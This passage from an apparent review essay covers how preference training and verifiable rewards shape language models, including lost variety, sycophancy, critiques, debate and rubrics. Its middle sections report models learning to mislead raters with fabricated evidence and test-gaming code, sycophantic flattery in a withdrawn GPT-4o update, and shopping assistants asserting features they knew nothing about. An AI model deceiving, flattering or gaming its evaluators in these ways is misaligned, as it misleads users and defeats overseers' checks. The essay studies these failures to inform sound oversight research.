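The gain grows slowly with the number of comparisons, $M$, because $M$ comparisons cover at most $2M$ answers, and the best of a large group is only a little better than the best of a small one. The highest of 100 random draws from a bell curve is on average 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the highest of 10,000 is 3.9. If the gain were exactly proportional to $\sqrt{\log M}$, going from 100,000 comparisons to 200,000 would increase it by about 3%. This rule also implies that developers should let a model move further from its starting point as they collect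 more data, but only in proportion to $\log M$.

Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with 600 to 300,000 comparisons, again with a large reward model as the judge. Their results clearly rule out growth in proportion to $M$ or $\sqrt{M}$, but are much less clear on whether growth follows $\sqrt{\log M}$ or $\log M$. For the smallest reward model, those two curves explained 99.2% and 99.0% of the variation, respectively. The researchers selected or reweighted existing answers instead of training a language model, and they leave tests with human judges to future work.

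### Why ties go to the familiar

Even a perfect prediction of raters' choices can lead to dull writing if raters prefer the familiar. Psychologists have long found that people like things they have met before and find easy to process. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call the resulting preference for familiar text typicality bias. They model a rater's score as true quality $q$ plus a bonus for text the base model finds likely:

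$$r(x,y) = q(x,y) + \alpha\log\pi_0(y \mid x)$$

Substituting this into the best solution gives

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}\; e^{q(x,y)/\beta}$$

When two answers are equally good, the bonus causes training to raise their original odds to the power $1+\alpha/\beta$, whereas without it the odds would stay the same. Suppose a model begins a story with one opening 90% of the time and with another, equally good one 10% of the time. If $\alpha = \beta$, the exponent is 2, so the odds go from 9:1 to 81:1, and the model uses the first opening about 99% of the time.

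The effect is even stronger when there are many alternatives. In the earlier example, 3% of the thousand goldfish jokes mention the fish's short memory. If each of the other jokes uses a different idea, all the ideas are equally good, and the exponent is 2, training raises the memory idea's share from 3% to 48%.

To measure the bias, Zhang and colleagues took 6,874 pairs of answers from a public collection in which raters had scored both correctness and overall helpfulness. The two answers in each pair had the same correctness score, but raters tended to give a higher helpfulness score to the one that was more probable under a base model. The estimate of $\alpha$ was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another.

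This is good evidence that raters favour typical text, but weaker evidence that they are wrong to do so. Two equally correct answers can differ in clarity, and clear writing may be more predictable. The researchers also measured average probability per token, so we can't simply combine their $\alpha$ with a developer's $\beta$ to predict how much variety a model will lose.

### How much variety models lose

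In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 100 open-ended requests from real users to more than 70 models and collected 50 answers per request from each model. Software scored each pair of answers for similarity in meaning, with identical answers scoring 1. In 79% of cases, the average similarity among one model's answers to a request was above 0.8. Answers from different models were also alike, with average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82. Two models in the same family wrote an identical motto for a social media page about success and wealth.

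*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda et al., 2026) objects that answers to the same request will look similar even when their ideas differ. One metaphor might compare time to a river and another to a thief, but both are short English sentences about time. Pairs with different ideas had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them scored above 0.8. In the original study, 61% of pairs scored above 0.8, even with a sampling method meant to increase variety. Some of the repetition is therefore real, though less than the raw scores suggest.

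Counting ideas directly also shows a lot of repetition. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 newer models for a metaphor about time, 80% of the answers used a river. But the river is one of the oldest metaphors for time, so people might choose it often too. The researchers tried to collect human answers for comparison but suspected that language models had written most of the submissions.

Neither study isolates the effect of training on human judgements, because both examined finished models. In *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026) compared two families of open models after each stage of training. They had each version write 200 very short stories and measured how predictable the stories were to a base model from the other family.

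| Stage that wrote the stories | OLMo-2: surprise compared with base model | Zephyr: surprise compared with base model |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on example answers | −9.2% | −24.9% |
| Direct preference optimisation | −7.0% | −24.0% |

Nearly all of the change came from training on example answers, and preference training added nothing on this measure. Preference training did make the stories more predictable to the fully trained model from the same family, so the writing may have kept moving towards a house style. A model could also write many different stories in plain prose, so predictable writing does not necessarily lack variety.

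Other researchers have found large losses of variety at the preference stage. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) reviews this work and reports that the stage at which most variety disappears differs between model families. One study it cites found that RLHF reduced variety in summaries but made no meaningful difference when models followed general instructions.

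Example answers can introduce repetition. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde, 2026) reports that earlier research traced one open model's habit of writing about lighthouses and men called Elias to 3,053 stories in its later training data.

### Fine-tuning in either direction

In experiments published in September 2026, Skobelev and colleagues showed that fine-tuning doesn't inevitably reduce the variety of a model's answers. They measured how often two independent answers to the same question match, then divided the model's rate by the human rate. A ratio above 1 means the model's answers match more often than people's do.

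On three large opinion surveys, three of the four models started with ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. After enough fine-tuning on people's actual answers, all four came close to 1. In programming, where the researchers measured how similar solutions were instead of counting exact matches, the ratios started between 0.74 and 1.64 and moved towards 1 from both sides, so fine-tuning reduced variety in the models that began with too much.

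A model that closely imitates a population's answers must also produce about the same variety of answers. But a model trained on preferences scores best by giving extra probability to whatever raters like. If raters favour familiar text, collecting more of their judgements will only teach the model that preference more accurately.

### Getting variety back

Developers could strengthen the KL penalty. In the example of the two story openings, doubling $\beta$ lowers the exponent from 2 to 1.5, and the rarer opening gets 3.6% of the output instead of 1.2%. But a stronger penalty also weakens the push towards better answers.

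Users can try to get more varied answers by changing the request. Zhang and colleagues ask a model for several answers with their probabilities, such as five jokes about coffee. They argue that asking for one joke produces the most typical joke, while asking for a distribution produces something closer to the range the base model learned. In creative writing, this method produced 1.6 to 2.1 times the measured variety of a direct request and recovered about two-thirds of the base model's variety. People also rated the results more highly.

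The probabilities may not be what helps, because *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that the technique did about as well as, or worse than, simply asking for many answers at once. That comparison used different tasks from Zhang and colleagues' poems, stories and jokes, so it doesn't settle the question for creative writing.

Rewording the prompt can also help. When Schaeffer and colleagues told models to write as a poet known for startling imagery, one measure of variety more than tripled. Among the answers the researchers could classify, the share with the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35%. But the effective number of different ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be chance. *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models*, however, found that simple changes to prompts and sampling did not restore enough variety in tests on book reviews and computer code.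 The paper adds that less variety can be an advantage in programming, where models more often converged on efficient solutions.

Banning overused answers tends to make models overuse others. Mozo Quesada and colleagues studied characters' names in 44,782 stories by 20 models. Lists of forbidden names made models repeat other names and use more invented ones. A better method was to have the model write a story with blanks for the names and then suggest several sets of names. Software that counted earlier choices picked a set with less-used names. This reduced the chance that two characters in a collection shared a name from 7.3% to 0.4%. The method relies on software recognising repetition, which is easy for names but would be much harder for plots.

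Lanchantin and colleagues changed how answers are paired for training. In ordinary preference training, engineers often pair the highest-scoring answer with the lowest-scoring one. The researchers instead chose the most unusual of the high-scoring answers and rejected the most common of the low-scoring ones. When they asked for random characters, variety in names, cities and occupations was up to 45.6% higher than with direct preference optimisation, and variety in stories rose by 74.6%. Quality, as scored by a reward model, remained similar.

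The method still depends on a score to decide which unusual answers are good enough. If the reward model has learned raters' preference for familiar jokes, it will score some of the best unusual ones too low to be included in the high-scoring group.

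## Judging work that people cannot reliably check

People know whether a joke made them laugh, but they are much less reliable judges of a literature review or a thousand lines of code, which can look excellent despite a serious mistake that is hard to find. If raters approve flawed work, training makes the model produce more of it. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) note in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* that checking takes more effort as models take more steps over a task. On tasks at the limit of expert ability, people may need a model's help to find errors at all.

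### Which faults belong to the method

Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) divided the problems of RLHF into two groups in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Better practice could fix the tractable problems, but solving the fundamental ones would require a method that is no longer RLHF. They describe the boundary as soft. The tractable problems include careless raters, raters who can't see everything relevant, models that pander to raters' biases, and loss of variety. They consider other problems fundamental: people judge difficult work poorly, models can exploit the gap between what is good and what people approve, and one reward model can't represent people who disagree.

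People can judge a model's work poorly. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022), people who checked a model's summaries missed over half of the critical errors, even with unlimited time.

Later work supports several of Casper and colleagues' claims. The three psychiatrists who rated mental-health answers by different standards disagreed in ways that one score can't represent. Researchers also found overoptimisation in methods that don't use a reward model. The claim that reinforcement learning reduces variety needs qualifying, because in some model families much of the lost variety is due to training on example answers. Later work gives less support to the best-known evidence that models learn to mislead their raters.

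### The study of misled raters

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) compared models before and after RLHF on two tasks with known answers. In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five people, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had the passage and three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct and could run their own tests on it.

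For reading, the researchers used two reward models during training, one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and the other on general votes from Chatbot Arena. For programming, they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests, because a pilot study had found that people mostly check programs with a few simple tests.

| Training reward | Change in approval (percentage points) | Raters' error rate | Wrong answers accepted |
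|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of arguments | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general votes | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed. The trained reading models produced more convincing fabricated evidence and more consistent arguments for wrong answers. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read but passed the raters' tests. On one problem, its program passed every test a rater wrote but only 26.8% of the full set, while the untrained model's program failed the rater's first test but passed 58.3% of the full set.

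In a control experiment, Wen and colleagues rewarded the models for being correct. Correctness improved, and raters' acceptance of wrong answers rose much less than under the original rewards. This suggests that the flawed rewards, rather than reinforcement learning itself, caused the problem.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll set out to build on the study and found serious faults in its code, which they describe in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* In the reading task, the software had cut the passages so short that about 86% to 88% of the questions were unanswerable. The reward models never saw the passages. Under these conditions, a model can learn to sound right but not to answer correctly.

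Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with general votes, using a newer model that could read the whole passage and reason step by step. They also gave the passage to the reward model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original study it stayed at about 50%. When they restored the cuts but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance, although it no longer fell as the reward rose. They tested only one of the three settings and did not repeat the study with human raters. In the programming task they found milder cuts, which might have encouraged dense code.

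In a version of the critique on the forum LessWrong, Wen and colleagues replied that many companies' training software cuts texts short. They said they had deliberately withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to check a long source.

The original raters did accept more wrong answers, so the study is still evidence that training can produce a model that misleads people. But it is poor evidence that ordinary RLHF does so, or to what degree. The main fault was what Casper and colleagues class as a tractable problem, a judge that couldn't see everything relevant. The replication supports that classification, because accuracy improved a great deal once the judge had the passage. This is only partly reassuring for open-ended work, because a developer often can't give a judge everything that bears on whether, for example, a business plan is good.

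### How agreement grows

A sycophantic model wins approval by agreeing with users, for example when one writes that she thinks Sydney is the capital of Australia. Casper and colleagues wrote in 2023 that it was unclear how far RLHF causes sycophancy. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026), Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia worked out when it does.

Take a prompt that contains a false belief, and suppose the starting model agrees with it in a share $p$ of its answers and corrects it in the rest. Ideal training multiplies each answer's probability by $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is its score and $\beta$ is the strength of the KL penalty. Let $m_1$ be the average of this factor over the agreeing answers and $m_0$ its average over the correcting ones. The share of agreeing answers then changes by

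$$\frac{p\,(1-p)\,(m_1 - m_0)}{p\,m_1 + (1-p)\,m_0}$$

Sycophancy therefore grows exactly when $m_1$ is larger than $m_0$. Suppose the model agrees with the user 20% of the time and every agreeing answer scores one point more than every correcting one. Training raises agreement to about 40% with $\beta = 1$ and to about 65% with $\beta = 0.5$. But if the model initially agrees in only one of every thousand answers, even $\beta = 0.5$ raises agreement to less than 1%, because training has so few agreeing answers to amplify.

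The reward model learns its scores from raters' choices. Shapira and colleagues look at pairs of answers in which one agrees with the user and the other corrects them, and average the log-odds that raters choose the agreeing answer. If this average is positive and the reward model fits the raters' choices exactly, agreeing answers get a higher mean score, and light training increases sycophancy. Under heavy training, a few answers with extreme scores can reverse this effect.

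It isn't enough for raters to prefer agreement in most pairs. Suppose they choose the agreeing answer 60% of the time in nine pairs out of ten, but only 1% of the time in the tenth, where that answer is absurd. The average log-odds of choosing agreement is slightly negative, because the one strong rejection outweighs the nine mild preferences.

To see how common the problem is, the researchers added a user's wrong belief to factual questions. For each question, they generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers and scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts. The researchers then sampled multiple answers to each prompt from a model and kept only the highest-scoring one. As they sampled more answers, sycophancy rose on the prompts where agreement scored higher and fell on the others, as the theory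 predicts.

Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the score of any answer that agrees with a false belief. The smallest penalty that stops agreement from growing on a given prompt is $\beta\log(m_1/m_0)$, or zero if that is negative. In the example above, the penalty is one point, which equals the agreeing answers' lead. They prove that this penalty changes the trained model as little as possible, but they did not test it. They report that earlier researchers reduced sycophancy with a similar penalty.

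The penalty on agreement requires software that can detect when the user is wrong and when an answer agrees with her, which is feasible for factual questions such as the names of capital cities. If a user shares a poem and says she thinks it is her best, there may be no fact to check, and the penalty could make the model harsher. Fixing the preference data might help more. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that people who rate answers to their own prompts reward agreement more than independent raters do, because they may believe the mistake in their prompt.

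### The update OpenAI withdrew

ChatGPT's users are raters of this kind, because they judge answers to their own questions. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to its GPT-4o model and began withdrawing it within days because it flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. In its first statement, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" (quoted in Willison, 2025).

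OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes, each of which had looked good separately, together weakened the main reward that had been limiting sycophancy. The company did not publish an experiment that separates the effects of these changes.

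OpenAI's pre-release tests mostly looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model liked it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no release test for sycophancy and released the model because of the users' response. It later called this the wrong decision and said it would let such concerns block a release even when the numbers look good.

This case is stronger evidence than the study by Wen and colleagues that real systems can learn to please people at their expense. It also suggests that the fault can be fixed, at least when it is this obvious. OpenAI noticed the change over a weekend and restored the earlier version, but a subtler shift might have gone unnoticed for much longer.

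### Critiques written by a model

A developer can also try to improve people's judgments, for example by having a model list the faults in a piece of work before a person judges it. This should help if checking a fault is easier than finding it. When Saunders and colleagues gave people model-written critiques of summaries, those people found about 50% more flaws. Summarising is partly open-ended, but most of these flaws can be checked against the original text.

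*Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), a study of people checking facts in AI answers, reports that the model's verdicts were better than people's when the model was confident, but that people did better when it was not, so it makes sense to send people the uncertain cases. People trusted the assistant about the right amount when they were shown search results and evidence, but relied on it too much when they saw its verdict, explanation and confidence.

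Scientific peer review is a more open-ended test, since no answer key can settle whether a paper is important. The AAAI-26 conference gave authors and reviewers AI-written reviews alongside human ones. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) analysed 320 written comments, in which respondents praised the AI reviews for catching technical mistakes that people had missed, but also complained that the AI reviews misread papers. These comments are opinions about the reviews and don't measure whether decisions improved.

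Critiques can also make judges agree for the wrong reason. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) describes a small trial in which four people rated a paper after reading the same AI critique. They gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6, while the original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. The critique may have helped them see the same faults or anchored them to one opinion. A trial with only one paper can't show which happened, but a developer who sees agreement rise after introducing critiques should not assume that accuracy has risen too.

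### Debate between models

A single critic can mislead a judge, so another proposal is to have two models argue for opposite answers. Each can win by exposing the other's mistakes, and the judge only has to decide which has the better case. This works if true claims are easier to defend than false ones.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) tested debate in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. The debaters had read a story, but the judges could see only the arguments and short quotations that software had checked against it. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% when they answered without help. An earlier experiment, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), found no benefit from a shorter form of debate, so whether debate helps depends on how it is set up.

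The reward models in the study by Wen and colleagues also scored arguments about stories they couldn't see, but without an opposing argument or checked quotations. Chandna and colleagues point out that these models could only reward an argument for sounding persuasive. Debate may therefore be most useful where a judge can't inspect the material directly.

Both debate experiments used questions with a right answer, so they don't show that debate works on open-ended tasks. Debate could help with the factual parts of an essay. But if two models argued about which version of a joke is funnier, the judge might choose the version with the better argument instead of the funnier one.

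### Teaching from easy cases and weak teachers

Another approach is for people to judge only the cases they understand and rely on the model to generalise to harder ones. In *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024), Sun, Yu and colleagues trained a reward model on the easier levels of competition mathematics problems. When they used it to choose among 1,024 attempted solutions per problem, a model with 34 billion parameters solved 52.5% of a test that included the harder levels.

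This works if the same qualities make easy and hard answers good. A valid step in algebra is valid in any problem, but a judge that has learned to spot a good pun may have learned little about satire. Laubrock's models show that this kind of transfer can fail, since they learned to spot AI writing in news but ranked chat messages backwards.

In weak-to-strong training, the teacher labels every case but is less accurate than the student could be. The student can still outperform the teacher. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-4 on labels from a model at the level of the much older GPT-2. When they added a loss term that encouraged GPT-4 to trust its own confident answers, it performed about as well as GPT-3.5 on standard language tasks.

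Results were much worse at predicting which chatbot answers people prefer, the test closest to open-ended work. Ordinary training on weak labels usually closed only about a tenth of the gap between the weak teacher and a strong model trained on correct labels.

In November 2026, Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, proved that the most accurate teacher need not be the best one. Suppose a student can reproduce some of its teacher's errors but not others. Let $I$ be the average squared size of the errors it can reproduce, $F$ that of the errors it can't, and $A$ the error it would make even with perfect labels. In the simplest case they study,

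$$\text{teacher's error} = I + F, \qquad \text{student's error} = A + I$$

The student therefore beats its teacher when $F$ is larger than $A$. Li and Cai describe two cases in which the teachers' error is 5. The student's error is 3 in the first case and 6 in the second. The formula gives these figures if $A$ is 2 in both cases and $I$ is 1 in the first and 4 in the second.

They also prove that the teachers' labels alone, however many there are, can't always reveal which teacher to trust. A developer also needs some correct labels, though the number depends more on how many teachers there are than on how complex the student is. The proofs cover only linear learners that minimise squared error, and language models are not linear.

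If something similar holds for language models, a rater who makes unpredictable mistakes could teach a model better than a more accurate rater who always favours long answers, because a preference for length is very easy to learn. Choosing between the two raters would still require some correct labels. For jokes, the best available substitute for correct labels is probably careful ratings from the intended audience.

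### Signs that a model is winning raters over

The clearest warning is a gap between immediate approval and later judgement. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained two shopping assistants on ratings from a language model that stood in for human raters. One assistant learned from ratings given straight after the conversation, and the other from ratings given after the rater had also seen a simulated outcome of the purchase. Two hundred people then shopped with one assistant or the other. Each shopper had a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and had to ask the assistant which products met it.

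| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Rating after the conversation (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (out of 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Buyers who regretted the purchase | 64% | 23% |

Ratings given right after the conversation would not have revealed any problem with the first assistant. Whether a television has 8K resolution is a matter of fact, but delayed ratings can also be useful for tasks without a factual answer. For example, a reader could say a week later whether an essay's argument still convinces her.

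Another sign is that a model makes more confident claims without more information. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) examined assistants from the same project, so it is not independent evidence. When an assistant had no information about the feature a shopper wanted, it claimed that the product had the feature 20.9% of the time before training on immediate ratings and 84.5% afterwards. Tests of the model's own probabilities suggested that it had become less likely to report the truth, rather than more confused about it.

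Developers can't rely on raters to notice errors. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) secretly swapped people's choices between texts, presenting the text they had rejected as the one they preferred. The participants failed to notice 91% of the swaps. Wu also found that corrupting between a sixth and a third of the labels used to train reward models halved the reward signal but hardly changed the models' accuracy on a standard test.

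A better check is to plant errors and count how many the judges accept. *EduPanel* (2026) describes a careful test of this kind for judges who have an AI assistant. Twelve experts first rated teaching videos alone and then saw an AI's scores, 26 of which the researchers had replaced with wrong ones. The experts knew that the AI could make mistakes but not that some had been planted. A developer could repeat such a test after each round of training, using errors in the model's own style. If raters accept more of the planted errors each time while their approval of the model keeps rising, some of that approval is probably for mistakes they no longer notice.

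## Replacing ratings with tests, rubrics and real outcomes

Persuasive writing can win over a human rater, but it doesn't change a proof checker's result. When a task has a fixed standard, developers can therefore use software instead of raters to score answers. Training on these scores is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Open-ended tasks have no complete standard, so researchers have looked for substitutes in written lists of criteria and in what happens after people act on an answer.

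### One problem and eight attempts

Suppose a model has to count the whole numbers from 1 to 99 that are divisible by neither 3 nor 5. It writes eight solutions, and software compares the last line of each with the correct answer, 53. Two are right. The other six get 47 because they subtract the multiples of 15 twice.

A right answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0. In the widely used method that Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, describe, software then compares each attempt with the rest of its group:

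$$\hat A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma_r}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward of attempt $i$, and $\bar r$ and $\sigma_r$ are the average and standard deviation of the group's rewards. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right solution gets a weight of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. Training makes the tokens of the right solutions more likely and those of the wrong ones less likely, in proportion to these weights.

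A correct solution gets more weight when successes are rare. If only one of the eight solutions had been right, its weight would have been +2.65. But if all eight fail, every reward equals the average, so every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. When a model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, 99.2% of groups of eight contain no success, so the model learns least from the hardest problems.

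This check covers only the final answer, so a solution that reaches 53 through two mistakes that cancel out gets the same weight as a sound one. Formal proofs avoid this weakness because a proof checker examines every step.

### From Olympiad problems to the Riemann hypothesis

*Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) describes Google DeepMind's AlphaProof as an early success. The system started with about 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians, then generated 100 million more by trial and error with a proof checker. It became the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

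The most famous result so far concerns the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how regularly the prime numbers are spread. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof that he had found with the company's Claude model. The proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language in which software can check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it the next day, after dozens of people had compiled the code, two separate tools had confirmed that it proves the right statement, and several independent proof checkers had accepted it. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, independently checked all 175,187 files and found that the proof relies only on Lean's three standard axioms.

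Checking a proof by computer doesn't explain it, so explaining it is still an open-ended task. Torres (2026) reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that Alpöge released only the code because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. Rubinstein has begun a readable account with the help of AI models, but his 265-page draft of 22 November reduces the hypothesis to 13 statements that it does not yet prove.

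We also can't infer from the proof how much verifiable rewards contributed, since Claude's training includes human text, example answers and much else. Expert guidance mattered too. Torres cites a *Quanta Magazine* report that Alpöge worked with Claude for months, whereas most of the 377 results OpenAI released in October came from a single prompt.

### Adding ability or bringing it out

A model that improves through RLVR may have learned new methods, or it may use its old ones more reliably. In 2025, Yue and colleagues tried to distinguish these possibilities using pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. According to Cai and colleagues' summary of the study, RLVR often improved results on a single attempt, but with many attempts the trained models did no better than their base models and sometimes did worse.

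Training can raise a model's success rate on a single attempt while lowering its success rate over many attempts. Suppose a base model solves one problem 30% of the time and another 2% of the time. Training raises the first figure to 95% but lowers the second to 0.1%, because the model now nearly always uses the method that suits the first problem. Average success on one attempt rises from 16% to about 48%. But with 256 attempts at each problem, the base model would almost certainly solve both, while the trained model would have only a 23% chance of solving the second.

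Pass@k can miss rare skills and count lucky guesses as skill. Answers on AIME, an American competition commonly used as a test, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right one 23% of the time. Cai and colleagues cite other studies that found real gains when they used measures that account for the reasoning or trained for longer.

Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, used software to break the internal activity of a small model (1.5 billion parameters) into thousands of patterns, many of which people can name. Short training on mathematics mainly strengthened a few patterns connected with layout, such as starting a new step or marking the final answer. When the researchers added those patterns to the base model's activity without training it, the share of answers that were both correct and properly marked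 rose from 5% to 19%, compared with 17.5% after reinforcement learning. Accuracy changed much less when correct answers were counted regardless of marking. The researchers estimate that adding the patterns recovers about 80% of the gain from training.

They also took 29 school mathematics problems that a related model got wrong before training and right afterwards. The untrained model solved all 29 within 64 attempts. This is good evidence that short training on easy problems mostly brings out existing ability, but weak evidence about hard problems. Du and colleagues themselves found that 2,000 more training steps raised accuracy from 30% to 41% with the marking ignored, which looks like a modest gain in reasoning.

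### Twenty-six bytes

In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) tested how small a change could still improve a model. They left its 7.6 billion parameters alone and used reinforcement learning to train 13 additional numbers (26 bytes), which adjust the model along fixed directions. Accuracy on school mathematics rose from 76% to 91%. Training the same 13 numbers to imitate example answers raised it to only 83%. The researchers think imitation did worse because the numbers also had to store the examples' incidental wording.

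Twenty-six bytes can't hold enough information to teach a model arithmetic, so the model must have had nearly all the necessary knowledge already. This is stronger evidence than the short programs of Vergara-Browne and colleagues, because a short program can set off a lot of further learning, while the 26 bytes here are everything that training added to the model.

But the size of the gain is less certain, because elsewhere in the paper the same untrained model scores 88% on the same school problems under a different set-up. Part of the rise from 76% may therefore come from presenting answers in the expected form, as in the study by Du and colleagues.

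The harder tests, six sets of mathematics problems, are more informative. On these, training just 196 numbers (under 400 bytes) delivered 87% of the improvement that came from training every parameter, but only 29% for a version of the model specialised in mathematics. Some of what full training does evidently requires more than 196 numbers. Morris and colleagues caution that the original training of models in this family may have included similar problems.

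### Moving the boundary

Cai and colleagues tried to deal with groups in which every attempt fails. They gave each model 256 attempts at each problem and sorted the problems by how many attempts the model needed. They then chose ten problems it could barely solve and ten that were slightly too hard, had a teacher model write worked solutions, and fine-tuned the model on those 20 examples. Next, they trained it with reinforcement learning on problems hard enough to be useful but not so hard that every attempt failed. They ran this cycle three times.

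The share of problems solved within 256 attempts rose by an average of 9.8 percentage points across five models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5 points. So training can extend what a model can do, but this gain can't be attributed to rewards alone, because the new methods came from the teacher's solutions. When teaching an open-ended skill, it may help to include a few examples just beyond the model's current ability, so that later feedback has new methods to reinforce.

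Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, studied a model that can search for information while it answers. Some questions needed two searches in a row. For example, the model must find out who directed a film before it can look up the director's nationality. They trained one copy of the model by reinforcement learning on 200 problems and another on worked examples of the same problems. Each copy then had 64 attempts at every test question.

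| Questions solved at least once, out of 100 | Untrained | Worked examples | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, no searching | 84 | 89 | 84 |
| Two separate searches | 82 | 85 | 86 |
| Two searches in a row | 77 | 73 | 81 |

On the chained questions, the copy trained with reinforcement learning solved five problems that the other copy did not, and failed one that the other solved. Zhai and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning extends what the model can do when a task requires combining steps. The numbers are too small for much confidence, because a split at least as uneven as five to one would occur about one time in five even if training made no difference. In mathematics, which neither copy had been trained on, each solved three problems that the other did not.

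The evidence for a difference between reinforcement learning and imitating worked examples is stronger. Nine chained questions were solvable only after reinforcement learning and one only after imitation, a split that would occur by chance about one time in 50. The researchers also found that reinforcement learning mostly favoured strategies the model already had, and that the model improved in how it used what it found rather than in what it searched for.

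### What a very long proof changes

The new mathematics doesn't clearly support either side of this dispute. Claude can't have copied a proof that did not exist, but Torres quotes the number theorist Filippo Nuccio as saying that the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. Anthropic had described an earlier partial result of Claude's as extending the reach of mathematicians' ideas, and the full proof may also combine known methods in a new way.

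For very long tasks, the distinction between learning a new ability and using an existing one more reliably starts to lose its meaning. Suppose a proof needs 1,000 correct steps in a row. A base model that gets each step right 90% of the time would finish the proof about once in $6 \times 10^{45}$ attempts. If training raised its reliability to 99.9% per step, without teaching it any new kind of step, it would finish 37% of the time. In the terms of the pass@k debate, the base model could already solve the problem because its chance was above zero, even though in practice nobody would ever have seen it finish the proof.

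Real models can notice and repair their mistakes, so these exact figures don't apply to Claude. But they show how training that only brings out existing ability could lead to results that no person or model had reached before. This effect has less room to operate in short open-ended work. A joke takes few steps, and a single wrong step is rarely what makes it dull.

### Rubrics as a bridge

An answer to a medical question has no single correct wording, but a doctor can list things a good answer should contain. Teachers have long marked essays with such lists, called rubrics. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) defines a rubric for language models as a set of criteria that are written down, organised, separable from one another, and specific enough for different graders to check independently.

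In training, a grader model reads each answer and decides whether it meets each criterion. The reward is the weighted share of the criteria that the answer gets right:

$$R = \frac{\sum_{w_k>0} w_k\, g_k + \sum_{w_k<0} |w_k|\,(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}$$

Here $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$, and $g_k$ is 1 if the grader finds that the criterion holds and 0 if not. Criteria with negative weights describe things to avoid. A rubric for a question about chest pain might give 5 points for advice to call an ambulance, 3 for asking how long the pain has lasted, and −2 for recommending a particular drug. An answer that advises calling an ambulance but doesn't ask about the pain's duration or recommend a drug scores 7 out of 10.

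Scoring answers with a rubric turns one hard judgement into several easier ones and lets a developer see why an answer scored well. It also brings back Polanyi's problem, since whoever writes the rubric can include only what she can put into words.

### Winning on the rubric and losing overall

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, May 2026) distinguishes two ways that training with rubrics can go wrong. The grader can misapply the rubric, or the rubric can leave out something important.

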